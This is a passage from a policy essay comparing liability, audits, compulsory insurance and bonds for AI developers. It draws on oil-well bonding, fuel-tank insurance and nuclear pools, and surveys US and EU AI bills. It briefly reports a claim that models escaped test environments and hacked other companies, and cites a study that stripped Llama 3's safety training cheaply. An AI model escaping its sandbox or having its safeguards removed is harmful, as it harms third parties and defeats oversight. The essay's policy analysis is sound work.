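|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab with a hosted model | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Rich company publishing weights | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| Small firm with a hosted model and $5 million | $250,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Small open-weight publisher with $50,000 | $625 | $500,000 | No |

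Ball expects certification to improve a developer's reputation with business customers, which might persuade the second and third developers to join. Certification would matter less to a publisher that gives its model away. Ball suggests that open-weight developers could have their own standards, which might cost less to meet, but the shield would still be worth only $625 to the small publisher.

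The proposal would attract the developers that lawsuits already influence most, and replace part of that influence with an audit. This could be an improvement if courts often punish careful labs or if the audits are demanding. Ball's main concern is the small number of companies building the most advanced models, so he may accept that most small publishers would stay out. That result would be less satisfactory if a small publisher could do serious harm by adapting one of those companies' open models.

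Letting developers choose among private auditors could reward leniency. Ball proposes letting the government revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would remove the shield from every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax auditors. But if one auditor had certified most of the industry, the government might hesitate to expose so many companies to lawsuits at once.

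Ball also suggests that the full shield could apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, a developer could have a weaker defence or none. Developers would then still have a reason to prevent large disasters, at least if they could pay the damages. But the shield would remove liability for everyday misuse, where courts can most easily make a large developer pay for the harm. Chen and Hua's analysis supports almost the opposite arrangement, with liability for ordinary accidents and required standards for catastrophes.

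A judgment-proof publisher has little reason to join under either version. Even if the small publisher in the table were certain to lose in court, it would pay only a tenth of what joining would cost.

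## Compulsory insurance and bonds for developers who cannot pay

A developer with almost nothing to lose has little reason to fear a lawsuit. A financial responsibility rule would require it to hold insurance, a bond or a minimum amount of assets before releasing a model, so that the developer or a third party has money at stake. Governments already use such rules in other industries. US owners of underground fuel tanks, for example, can comply through insurance, a surety bond, a letter of credit, a trust fund or several other arrangements, according to EPA (2014).

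### How each rule changes the developer's choice

An insurer that covers the full harm *h* expects to pay *p(x)·q·h*. If it can see how much care the developer takes and charges exactly that amount, the developer minimises

*x + p(x)·q·h*.

The developer's own assets, *y*, no longer appear in the calculation. In the earlier example, a release could do $10 million of harm, and $300,000 of testing cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. If victims are certain to sue, the premium is $1 million without the tests and $400,000 with them. Even a poor developer then saves $600,000 on the premium by spending $300,000 on tests.

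With a surety bond, a third party promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the developer doesn't. Oil & Gas Journal's *Raising supplemental bonding ups small company liabilities* explains that sureties, unlike insurers, can often demand repayment from the firm, though a bankrupt firm has little to repay them with. With a cash bond, the developer deposits its own money. A minimum-asset rule lets developers keep their money but bars those who have too little.

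Suppose two small firms each have $1 million and expect to earn $900,000 from this release, while a volunteer has $50,000 and earns nothing. The careful firm always does the tests, but the careless one does them only if they save it more than they cost. With no rule, the careless firm skips the tests because they would reduce its expected damages by only $60,000.

| Rule | Careful firm | Careless firm | Volunteer |
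|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million of insurance, priced on care | Tests, releases and keeps $200,000 | Has to test or leave | Cannot pay the $400,000 premium |
| $10 million surety bond at a flat price of $400,000 | Tests, releases and keeps $160,000 | Releases without testing and keeps $400,000 | Cannot pay for the bond |
| $10 million in cash or assets | Leaves unless it can raise $9 million | Leaves, or raises the money and then tests | Leaves |

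The flat-price bond fails because the surety bears most of the loss instead of the firm. A sensible surety would find out about the tests and adjust its price, as an insurer would. The asset rule gives a strong incentive to any firm that can meet it, but it treats the two small firms alike.

The required cover can be smaller than the harm. In this example, slightly more than $5 million of insurance would make the tests worthwhile for the developer, if the premium depended on how careful the developer is. The premium would be half that of full cover, but victims of an accident would not receive the rest of their compensation.

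Insurance can make a developer less careful if the premium doesn't depend on the care it takes, a problem economists call moral hazard. A developer with $6 million of its own would do the tests if uninsured, but not if an insurer took over the risk for a fixed premium.

Insurance also doesn't make anyone easier to sue. If victims of an open-weight model have a one-in-eight chance of winning, testing lowers the publisher's premium only from $125,000 to $50,000, so the publisher still won't test. Weil and Arnold (2025) make the general point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that premiums stop tracking risk wherever companies escape liability for the harm they do.

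### When an insurer's audit can replace a public one

An insurer that bases premiums on how much care a developer takes has to be able to measure that care, so it may require an audit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes insurers that monitor customers, enforce private safety codes and refuse to cover those who don't meet them. Unlike the factories in Gujarat that chose their own auditors, an insurer also has a reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the auditor misses something.

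A public audit would then add little if the insurer covered nearly all the possible harm, victims could sue successfully, and developers couldn't find a more lenient insurer. These conditions often aren't met. The same paper gives examples of insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Policy limits are another problem, because an insurer that will never pay more than $10 million has no reason to demand tests that only make a $1 billion accident less severe. Where the law requires both insurance and an audit, the insurer and the regulator could at least use the same report, so the developer pays for it once.

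### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Texas provides some of the best evidence on what happens when small firms have to guarantee their liabilities. Oil producers are supposed to plug wells they stop using, because unplugged wells can leak into groundwater. Producers that go bankrupt leave "orphan" wells to the state. In 2001 the legislature required every producer to post a bond or equivalent security. A later bill, *H.B. No. 2482*, gives the basic rate as $2 per foot of well depth, or $10,000 for a 5,000-foot well.

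Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by comparing firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply.

Many of the smallest producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 14.9% of producers active before 1997 left that year, up from 9.2% the year before. In the smallest fifth, with revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, the exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3%. In the largest fifth, it rose from 7.0% to 7.1%. Neighbouring Louisiana had no similar jump in exits.

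Most of the oil production continued under new operators. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases (sites with one or more wells) changed hands that year, compared with 9.0% in the years before and after. Good leases were especially likely to change hands. The smaller 80% of firms cut their production by about 5% when they became bonded. Boomhower concludes that most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records, and that some of the rest may have cost society more than it was worth.

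The environmental improvement was large:

- Departing firms had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month. After the rule, they left about three.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%.
- Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69% for each active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for the change in Louisiana.

Violations fell among small firms but hardly at all among large ones, as expected if the threat of bankruptcy had been protecting the small firms. The blowout figures are harder to interpret because the records often don't identify the operator. Some of the improvement also came from changes in who was drilling. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small drillers with the worst records left altogether.

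Bonds did this even though they were small compared with the damage. Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well does $119,900 of harm, nearly all of it by putting groundwater at risk. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that in 11 of 13 states, state bonds didn't cover even the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

Some of the firms that left may have been safe ones that could not get a bond. The advocacy group Western Organization of Resource Councils says sureties typically charge 1% to 5% of a bond's value each year, which would be only $100 to $500 for the 5,000-foot well. But when legislators considered relaxing the rule in 2003, supporters of the change argued that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. A surety has to investigate small customers too, and may not find that worth doing for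 a few hundred dollars.

Firms can also pass a liability on before it falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue US wells are especially likely to move to low-revenue firms, and that new owners are less likely to plug the wells they acquire. A rich AI company could likewise give a risky model to a poor organisation to publish, unless the bond had to stay with the model.

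### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

The fuel-tank rules show what happens when the price of cover depends on how careful the owner is. Since the late 1980s, US petrol stations have had to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged all owners about the same, typically $100 per tank a year, however old or rusty the tank was. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

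Private premiums varied widely. One large insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10% to 20%. In 1997, one of three insurers asked for quotes refused to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

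| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere as federal technical standards took effect, but they fell by about 1.5 more per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois. Over eight years that comes to more than 3,000 leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, and Yin and colleagues ask for the result to be repeated in other states. But Michigan's leaks also fell by a larger percentage, and its stations removed old tanks faster than those in Illinois.

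The insurance rule did not close more stations overall. Compliant owners paid perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 more a year, too little to ruin a business that had cost $100,000 or more to set up. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout and leaked less. The rest arose because the stations that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks. In Texas, many firms left. The outcome for petrol stations was milder, probably because even a small one has steady revenue.

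Michigan went on inspecting 30% to 40% of its tank facilities each year, about as many as Illinois and more than Indiana, and federal equipment standards applied in all three states. The change in Michigan was that careless owners began to pay more. These facts give less support to R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*, which treats the tank programme as a contest that insurance won against government inspection. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) does make a good argument for letting insurers share the work, because a regulator can check an insurance certificate much more easily than whether a firm follows safe practices.

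AI insurers would have a harder job than tank insurers, who can use records of thousands of past leaks to estimate how much a tank's age and material affect its risk of leaking. There is no comparable record of the harm AI models do with and without a given safeguard.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is closer to AI because its accidents are rare but could be enormous. US law combines licensing and inspection by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with compulsory cover under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

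The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total cover at $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that. In return for the cap, operators must waive certain legal defences after a serious accident, so victims can collect more easily.

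The pool is better at compensating victims than at encouraging care. Suppose an accident did $10 billion of harm. Insurance would pay the first $500 million, and owners would owe $100 million of the rest for each reactor they own. An owner with a single reactor would pay only 1% of the cost of its own accident, although it would also lose the reactor. The pool does give owners a reason to care about one another's safety, since each may have to pay for a competitor's mistake. But the inspectors still have to do much of the work of making each plant safe.

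Critics call the cap a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers would bear any harm above it and operators pay nothing for that protection. Defenders point out that bankruptcy limits what any company can be made to pay, and that one utility acting alone might have much less than $16 billion. The cap is a subsidy compared with a system in which operators paid for all the harm they caused, but the Act may well get victims more money than ordinary bankruptcy would.

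The subsidy's size depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm, the subsidy for the uncovered part would be worth about $84,000 a year per reactor. If the chance were one in 100,000, the subsidy would be worth about $840,000.

A few large AI labs could form a similar pool, but small publishers could not, because the pool depends on its members being able to make payments that fall due after an accident.

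### Can insurers cover AI?

In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, and the insurance-data company Verisk prepared standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the market can't cover an AI catastrophe because insurers have no stable record of losses to base prices on, and because the damage could exceed what any one insurer could pay.

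Insurers may still sell specialised cover for risks that general policies exclude. Ordinary policies exclude nuclear accidents, for example, but American Nuclear Insurers sells a site policy that covers them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes nuclear power as one of its models and favours a compulsory scheme in which a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, covers a few major AI developers against catastrophes. That insurer would have no rivals to undercut its prices and could afford to employ experts. The paper would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries, and it would leave out routine harms, where customers already demand some safety. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, although a single-insurer scheme would exclude most of the market.

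The proposal doesn't deal with small publishers, and it can't provide unlimited cover. A $16 billion pool would pay for less than 0.2% of the damage from the $10 trillion pandemic considered earlier, so the insurer would have only a weak incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

AI Frontiers proposes raising money from investors instead, through "catastrophe bonds", which work differently from the bonds in Texas. Investors put up cash, the developer pays them a yearly return, and they lose the cash if a defined disaster occurs. Labs that did badly in independent safety assessments would have to pay a higher return. AI Frontiers estimates that five labs paying $10 million a year each could raise $350 million to $500 million of cover.

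This protection is expensive, since the labs would pay five to seven times the losses investors expect. Unlike liability insurance, though, a bond could pay out when a measurable event occurred, without waiting for a victim to win in court. That might help when nobody can tell whose model did the damage. Someone would still have to define the event in advance, and a fund shared by the whole industry would give each lab less reason to be careful.

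For everyday injuries, Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for companies selling AI would make people pay for insurance twice. Someone hurt by a faulty AI product may already have health insurance. If the seller must also insure against the same hospital bill, it raises its prices to cover the premium. This can leave consumers worse off if the extra insurance costs more than the gain in safety is worth.

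This is a good reason not to assume that more insured liability is always better, especially for minor injuries. It has less force where victims are uninsured, as with many losses from fraud, or where the harm would be too large for their insurers to cover as well. It also applies more to strict liability than to compulsory insurance, since a government could require insurance while keeping negligence as the liability rule.

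### A publisher with no income

Whether an open-weight publisher can afford cover depends on what it publishes. Most small models are probably harmless. If a release had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $1 million claim, a fair premium would be $100, and a university or a charity could insure hundreds of such models under one policy. A premium of $400,000 would reflect a much larger expected harm, which somebody will bear if the model is released. A publisher that cannot find a sponsor to pay that premium has at least some reason to doubt that the release is worth making.

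A publisher without income can't charge the people who benefit from its work, so it may be unable to afford insurance even if that work is valuable. The premium would also be well above the expected cost of claims, because the insurer has to examine the model and will add a margin because it is unsure of the risk. Insurers usually sell cover a year at a time, but copies of the weights may circulate for decades. The publisher would have to pay for all those years at the start, or somebody would have to keep paying after it had disbanded. A government could waive the insurance requirement for models that pass a cheap initial test, and pay part of the cost for valuable ones that don't.

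It could also put the duty on the websites that host models. Hugging Face and similar companies have revenue, and one policy could cover many publishers. Suppose a site hosts two million models, of which 100 are dangerous enough to have expected claims of $400,000 each. A fee of $20 per model would cover the $40 million total. But a flat fee would repeat the mistake of the state tank funds, since a publisher would pay $20 whether or not it tested its model.

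If the insurer instead based the host's premiums on each model's risk, the host would want the dangerous models tested. In the running example, spending $300,000 to test a model would cut the host's premiums by $600,000. Removing the model would save still more, and the host would often do that because it earns little from any one free model. DuPont similarly stopped supplying implant makers.

Companies that sell access to open models have a stronger reason to keep offering them, because they earn money from each one. They can add the premium to their prices, and they have logs that help to trace harm. Requiring these companies to carry the insurance would leave hobbyists free to publish and would still protect many ordinary users. It would do much less about a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them at home. For models that criminals could use to do serious damage, insurance sold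 to distributors is therefore a poor substitute for an audit before release.

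## How current AI laws and bills combine audits and liability

American legislators are adding audits to an existing liability system. Their audit laws contain little about lawsuits, and their liability bills contain little about audits, so courts usually connect the two. As of 5 December 2026, Illinois was the only state to have enacted a requirement for yearly outside audits of frontier developers (those that train the most capable general-purpose models), and Congress had passed none of the federal bills. The European Union has linked audits and liability more deliberately, through its AI Act and a revised directive on defective products.

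### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, but they don't have to hire an outside auditor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they have much of the relevant expertise, and gives government bodies ways to check their claims.

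Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a lab that brings in $20 billion a year. A person injured by a model can't sue for a breach of SB 53 but can still sue for negligence, and complying with SB 53 doesn't make the lab immune. In a negligence suit, the lab's published framework may be useful evidence, because a lab that ignored its own written precautions will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

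New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 does, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes this requirement as the law's main distinguishing feature. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Transparency Coalition reports that SB 315 also has rules on keeping and publishing the audit results. This brings Illinois closer than the other two states to using audits and liability together. A victim who sues under ordinary law may be able to cite an independent auditor's findings as well as the developer's own account. But a yearly audit may come months after an open-weight model's weights are online. Illinois developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, but they write that report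 themselves.

California has begun regulating AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. AB 1405, a 2026 law, bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. The state may go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November it published recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

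### Two levels of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal audit proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. They had published a broader draft a month earlier, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in a House committee. Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

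The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year it must hire an independent auditor to check whether it followed its own published framework. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department must also assess whether that developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill therefore holds only very large developers to a standard beyond their own framework.

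The bill treats safeguards as "good enough" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Economists would ask for more, because a precaution can be worth its cost even when the release would be beneficial without it. If the amounts in the running example are multiplied by 1,000, a release could do $10 billion of harm, and $300 million of testing would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. If the release is worth $3 billion, its benefits exceed the $1 billion of expected harm even with no testing. An auditor who applied only the bill's definition could pass the release without the tests, although they would save society $300 million after their cost. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would run them, so liability could fill this gap in the audit standard. The bill also requires developers to explain how they adopt widely accepted safety practices, which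 may lead to the same tests.

Large developers choose their own auditors and may pay them, as the factories in Gujarat did, although neither may have a financial interest in the other. Licensed organisations face tougher rules. The Commerce Department must revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer failed to carry out its recommendations. According to IAPP, the June draft shielded these organisations from liability. With such a shield, victims could not sue an auditor as PIP's victims sued TÜV Rheinland, so the auditor's main worry would probably be losing its licence.

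The July text has no separate category for open weights. If a lab hosts a model first and releases the weights later, the release can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

The bill also lets the government stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Even the largest lab would notice a penalty of that size, whereas the $1 million penalty under SB 53 might cost less than delaying a product.

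These provisions concern incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Someone who loses money to a phishing email, for example, has to rely on other law. Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

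The July text would have stopped states from adding their own substantive duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the November revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Illinois could then keep its audit requirements where they are stricter than the federal ones.

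### Government evaluators and the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who published an outline on 19 November and the text on 2 December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rank it as the strongest of three serious federal bills. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

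Government evaluators don't need to please developers to win contracts. But the government would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists who work for the labs and existing evaluators. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Liability should work fairly well for accidents like these, because a hacked company has lawyers, the model's logs may show what happened, and the developer can often pay damages. The rule would do less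 about deliberate misuse, such as a criminal's phishing campaign, because the model does what its user intended. Deliberate misuse is the main worry with open weights.

This is the closest Congress has come to proposing audits and liability in one bill. For a publisher with little money, though, only the power to block a release would make much difference.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further on prior approval. It would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues say this would put the Trump administration's current approach into law. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The largest American labs may therefore have auditors before Congress votes on any of these bills.

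### What companies and campaigners have asked for

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. Registered evaluators would review these developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

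Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but the department could not halt one itself. The bill would also override some state laws. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures on 30 November, including independent evaluators with the same access as employees and government power to block unsafe models.

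In a letter published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen campaign groups asked the Senate in September for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. They also urged Congress to let states pass stricter laws, but they did not include liability among their minimum demands. This is probably because they are worried about catastrophes, for which compensation would come too late and might never be paid in full. A rich lab might prefer audits to lawsuits for a different reason, which is that it can plan for the cost of an audit.

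Technology companies have mainly objected to a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent laws cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible for a small company selling an AI service in every state, but it has little bearing on the state frontier laws, which do not cover such companies.

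### Bills that rely on lawsuits

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, published in March 2026, would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against AI developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would cover financial loss as well as physical injury. The draft would also treat a company that deploys an AI product as a developer if it substantially modifies the product. A small firm that fine-tuned an open model and used it in its business could face the same claims as the original developer. If both companies contributed to the harm, a victim could collect the full damages from the richer one.

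An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, contains separate rules for developers and deployers and would require foreign providers to register an agent. Registration might make it easier to sue a foreign company, but an anonymous publisher is unlikely to register. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would give developers a conditional shield against liability in return for disclosure, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. This resembles a compliance defence, except that developers earn protection by publishing information, whether or not an outsider has examined the model.

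The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, relies on liability more than any other proposal and requires no audit. Developers that used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run would be strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their frontier models. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Following industry practice would not be a defence, so passing an audit presumably wouldn't be either.

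The bill's clause on open weights would make a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model, or by any model derived from it, within five years of release. The clause would override courts' reluctance to apply strict liability after a dangerous object has left its maker's control. But the bill's general rule has no five-year limit, so a court might have to decide whether that rule still applies to open weights after five years.

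Suppose a volunteer with $50,000 fine-tunes a rich company's open model, and a criminal uses the result to do $2 billion of damage. The bill exempts the volunteer, the website that hosted the file and any university involved, although other laws still apply to them. The company that trained the original model would owe the full $2 billion if the harm was foreseeable. In Shavell's terms, the bill replaces the volunteer's assets, *y*, with the company's. This gives the company a strong reason to test what people could do with its weights before publishing them, or not to publish them, though it gives the volunteer no new reason to be careful.

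Victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm. Proof could be especially hard when the harm consists of thousands of small losses, because the victims would also have to show that the total passed $1 billion. The bill also has no insurance requirement, so a lab would still have too little incentive to prevent harms larger than its assets.

### The European Union's two laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then run evaluations, including adversarial tests, as well as reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine developers that break the rules.

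Publishers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Most people who modify a model do not take on its provider's duties, because under the Commission's guidelines fine-tuning normally triggers them only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than that, so it normally would not trigger them.

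The AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries and some property damage caused by defects, even if they were careful. Victims still have to show a defect, so the directive is less strict than the Future of Life Institute's bill. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, which would probably exclude many victims of phishing.

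Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm suffered. An official evaluation that found a breach could therefore help a victim. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. Meeting the safety requirement does not give the manufacturer general immunity, so a favourable evaluation would not end the case. This leaves manufacturers with more incentive to exceed the standard than a compliance defence would.

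The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells can be. Like other exemptions for publishers without money, this one probably changes the hobbyist's behaviour very little. A rich company that gives away weights to attract customers could find it harder to show that its release was non-commercial.

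The Commission has withdrawn a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims bring fault-based claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses calls to revive the idea, partly because of accidents during testing and before commercial release. The product directive covers such accidents poorly, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

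### The laws and bills compared

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds below are those in the July text.

| Law or bill | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main developers covered | Outside check | Claims by victims | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | No required audit | Ordinary law, with no shield | Same duties |
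| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to California | No required audit | Ordinary law, with no shield | Same duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Yearly audit | Ordinary law | Audit may come after release |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, under revision | Over 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years | Yearly audit, plus a licensed assessor for the largest | Separate bill proposed | Release can trigger a new assessment |
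| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators | Developer liable for unintended actions | Testing before release |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Commission may test or appoint experts | None under the Act | Partial exemption, but not for systemic risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of any size | None | Strict liability for defects | Non-commercial open-source software exempt |
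| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Model text for states | Over about 10²⁶ operations | None | Strict liability for catastrophes | Liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years |

### Do the thresholds exempt the wrong developers?

The American audit proposals concentrate on large labs and leave out small publishers, although lawsuits already influence large labs most and small publishers least. In the earlier illustration with rich and poor developers, applying a standard only to the rich was worse than having no standard. That result assumed that a poor developer could do as much harm as a rich one and that a rich one could pay for any harm it did. Supporters of the thresholds can dispute both assumptions.

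In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act's focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models". New dangers do tend to appear first at the largest labs, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Even a rich lab could not pay for the worst catastrophes, so it needs to be audited as well as held liable. King adds in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed assessors can adapt to new capabilities more easily than detailed statutory rules can.

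But the largest labs do not keep their lead for long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap is longer when measured against unreleased models. A dangerous ability found only in a large lab's model this year could be available to download next year. The delay gives companies time to repair their software and regulators time to learn what to test for, but it doesn't justify permanently exempting the open model that arrives later.

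Computing power does not reliably identify that model either. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2025, used 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each piece of text and trained on 15.5 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb is to multiply these two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the American threshold and 30% of the European one. Newer open models have probably used more, but better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power.

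The FRONTIER Act makes this problem harder to correct. Its July text lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could one day help someone make a biological weapon, Congress would have to change the law before officials could require an audit.

Most small publishers adapt other people's models, and some dangerous changes take little time or computing power. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so someone might argue that a modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But the person who modified it would escape the audits, which apply only to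 developers that have spent at least $1 billion.

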